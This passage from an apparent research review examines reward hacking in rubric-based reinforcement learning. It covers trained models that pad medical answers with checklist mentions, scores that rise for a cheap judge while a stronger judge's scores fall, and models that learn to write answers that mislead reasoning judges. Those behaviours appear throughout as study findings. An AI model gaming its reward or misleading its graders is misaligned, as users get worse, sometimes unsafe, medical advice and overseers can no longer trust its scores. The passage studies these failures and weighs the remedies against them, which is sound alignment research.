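One judge found that training had almost always improved the scientific answers, while the other found that it had usually made them worse. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges evidently disagreed about whether the extra material was worth the length. Both agreed that training had made the medical answers worse and the writing better.

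### Adding up the points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* identifies the weighted sum as another cause of failure. A weighted sum lets minor merits make up for a serious fault, as Sadler objected.

The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics that typically had 20 to 30 criteria. The model's score on HealthBench's criteria for individual cases rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physicians' criteria not used in training, such as whether a reply states an emergency referral clearly. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the replies and agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another.

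The incentive to name checklist items without discussing them was present before training. The team edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Adding such a mention raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, less than the change from a harmless paraphrase.

The team then kept the wording of all the criteria and changed only how they were combined. In one version, the judge received the criteria already sorted into two to five groups, and an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in that group. In another, the judge read the whole checklist and gave a single score from 1 to 10. Both versions recovered about a third of the lost points or slightly more. Halving the limit on answer length made answers 42% shorter but recovered almost none of the lost points, so length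 alone did not cause the loss.

Combining the two changes mattered less in science, where neither recovered much. Many of the science criteria required a derivation or an explanation, so a model couldn't satisfy them just by naming something.

### Hiding part of the rubric

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the exploitation of rubrics as overfitting, meaning that a model fits one fixed estimate of quality too closely. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) adapted a common remedy for overfitting in neural networks by leaving a random share of the criteria out of the reward at each training step. Their method scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stay comparable.

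To measure reward hacking, the team graded the model every 20 steps on prompts outside its training data, using both the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much. Without dropout, Claude's score for Qwen3-8B on difficult medical prompts peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two grew from 29 points to as much as 44. If GPT-4o-mini were simply too generous by a constant amount, the gap would not have grown.

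The table compares training without dropout and with about half the criteria left out, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Measure | Medical, no dropout | Medical, dropout | Science, no dropout | Science, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge's score | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Gap between the judges, in points | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline but left most of the gap. This makes sense, because half of an incomplete rubric is still incomplete and the same judge still applies it. In a simplified analysis, the team shows that leaving out each criterion with probability f multiplies an answer's average lead over its group by 1 − f, which GRPO's scaling then cancels. What remains is noise, with variance

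f(1 − f) × Σ wₖ²δₖ²

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and δₖ is the difference between the answer's result on it and the group's average. The noise is greatest for an answer that owes its lead to one heavy criterion. Dropout may therefore discourage tricks aimed at a single criterion more than broad improvements, though the team treats this as an intuition and not a proven mechanism.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect. One rubric, for a question about the usual age range for an elbow injury in children, has three criteria about how rare the injury becomes after age five. If a requirement appears twice and f is 0.5, independent dropout removes both copies only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together removes both half the time, and this raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science. The elbow injury rubric also requires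 the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a criterion that a model can meet mechanically.

The medical result is uncertain because most settings had only one training run. Two dropout runs on a 4-billion-parameter model had medical scores of 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The 3.1-point difference between those runs is larger than the gain for the 8-billion-parameter model. The seven-point gain in science is more convincing.

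### How much each remedy recovers

The next table compares how much of the measured loss each remedy prevented. For dropout, the loss is the fall from the best score without dropout. For the other remedies, it is the fall from the untrained model's score.

| Remedy | Field | Loss without remedy | Loss with remedy | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger training judge | Medical | 2.26 of 7 | 0.95 | 58% |
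| Stronger training judge | Science | 1.65 of 7 | 0.31 | 81% |
| One score for the whole checklist | Medical | 28.1 of 100 | 17.4 | 38% |
| Criteria grouped, all required | Medical | 28.1 of 100 | 19.2 | 32% |
| One added criterion | Medical | 28.1 of 100 | 19.9 | 29% |
| Shorter answers | Medical | 28.1 of 100 | 27.0 | 4% |
| Rubric dropout | Medical | 3.0 of 100 | 1.1 | 63% |
| Rubric dropout | Science | 17.1 of 100 | 10.1 | 41% |

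The studies used different models and measures, so the remedies can't be ranked by their percentages. Under the added criterion, an answer had to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. The team also rewrote the grouped criteria to include conditions for failure, and combining these with the added criterion prevented 61% of the loss. This is encouraging, but the added criterion is nearly the same as the physicians' criteria, so using it partly trained the model on what the test measures.

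Changing the weights of criteria did not help in either study that tried it. Tripling the weight of critical criteria barely changed the medical score, and a method that favoured criteria on which answers differed did worse than ordinary training. Another approach, used in *RubricArmor* (2026), is to correct the rubric before training starts.

### Training on a holistic score

Dropping the rubric would remove the checklist that models learn to exploit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the older approach, in which nobody has to write criteria because a reward model learns to score answers by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to people's choices between pairs of answers.

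Models exploit these scores too. Yang and colleagues note that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same rise, peak and decline with learned reward models in 2023. According to *RubricBench* (2026), models can raise such scores through verbosity or a superficial tone. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes the problem to compressing many goals into one number and argues that explicit criteria leave less room for exploitation. But when the criteria are combined in a weighted sum, the model still learns from one number, which can hide a lot, as the medical results show.

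In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B's holistic scores, from 0 to 9, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to reproduce them. When those judges scored answers without reasoning first, the models trained against them earned higher and higher rewards while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Giving these judges rubrics did not solve the problem.

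Models trained against judges that reasoned before scoring learned to write answers that mislead judges. The models also got high scores from GPT-OSS-120B, which made the reasoning judges seem to work much better. One model with 8 billion parameters won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. GPT-OSS-120B's good results as the stronger training judge in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues therefore don't mean that it is safe from exploitation.

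Training on a holistic score therefore moves the problem from the written list to the judge's learned standard. That standard may omit less, but its omissions are harder to find. Mahmoud and colleagues could count how much of a rubric's weight rewarded inclusion, which nobody can do for a single learned score. None of these studies trained the same model with a rubric and with a learned preference score under otherwise equal conditions, so it is unknown which does less damage. The closest comparison is the medical experiment in which one overall score replaced the weighted sum, but the judge in that experiment still received the full checklist.
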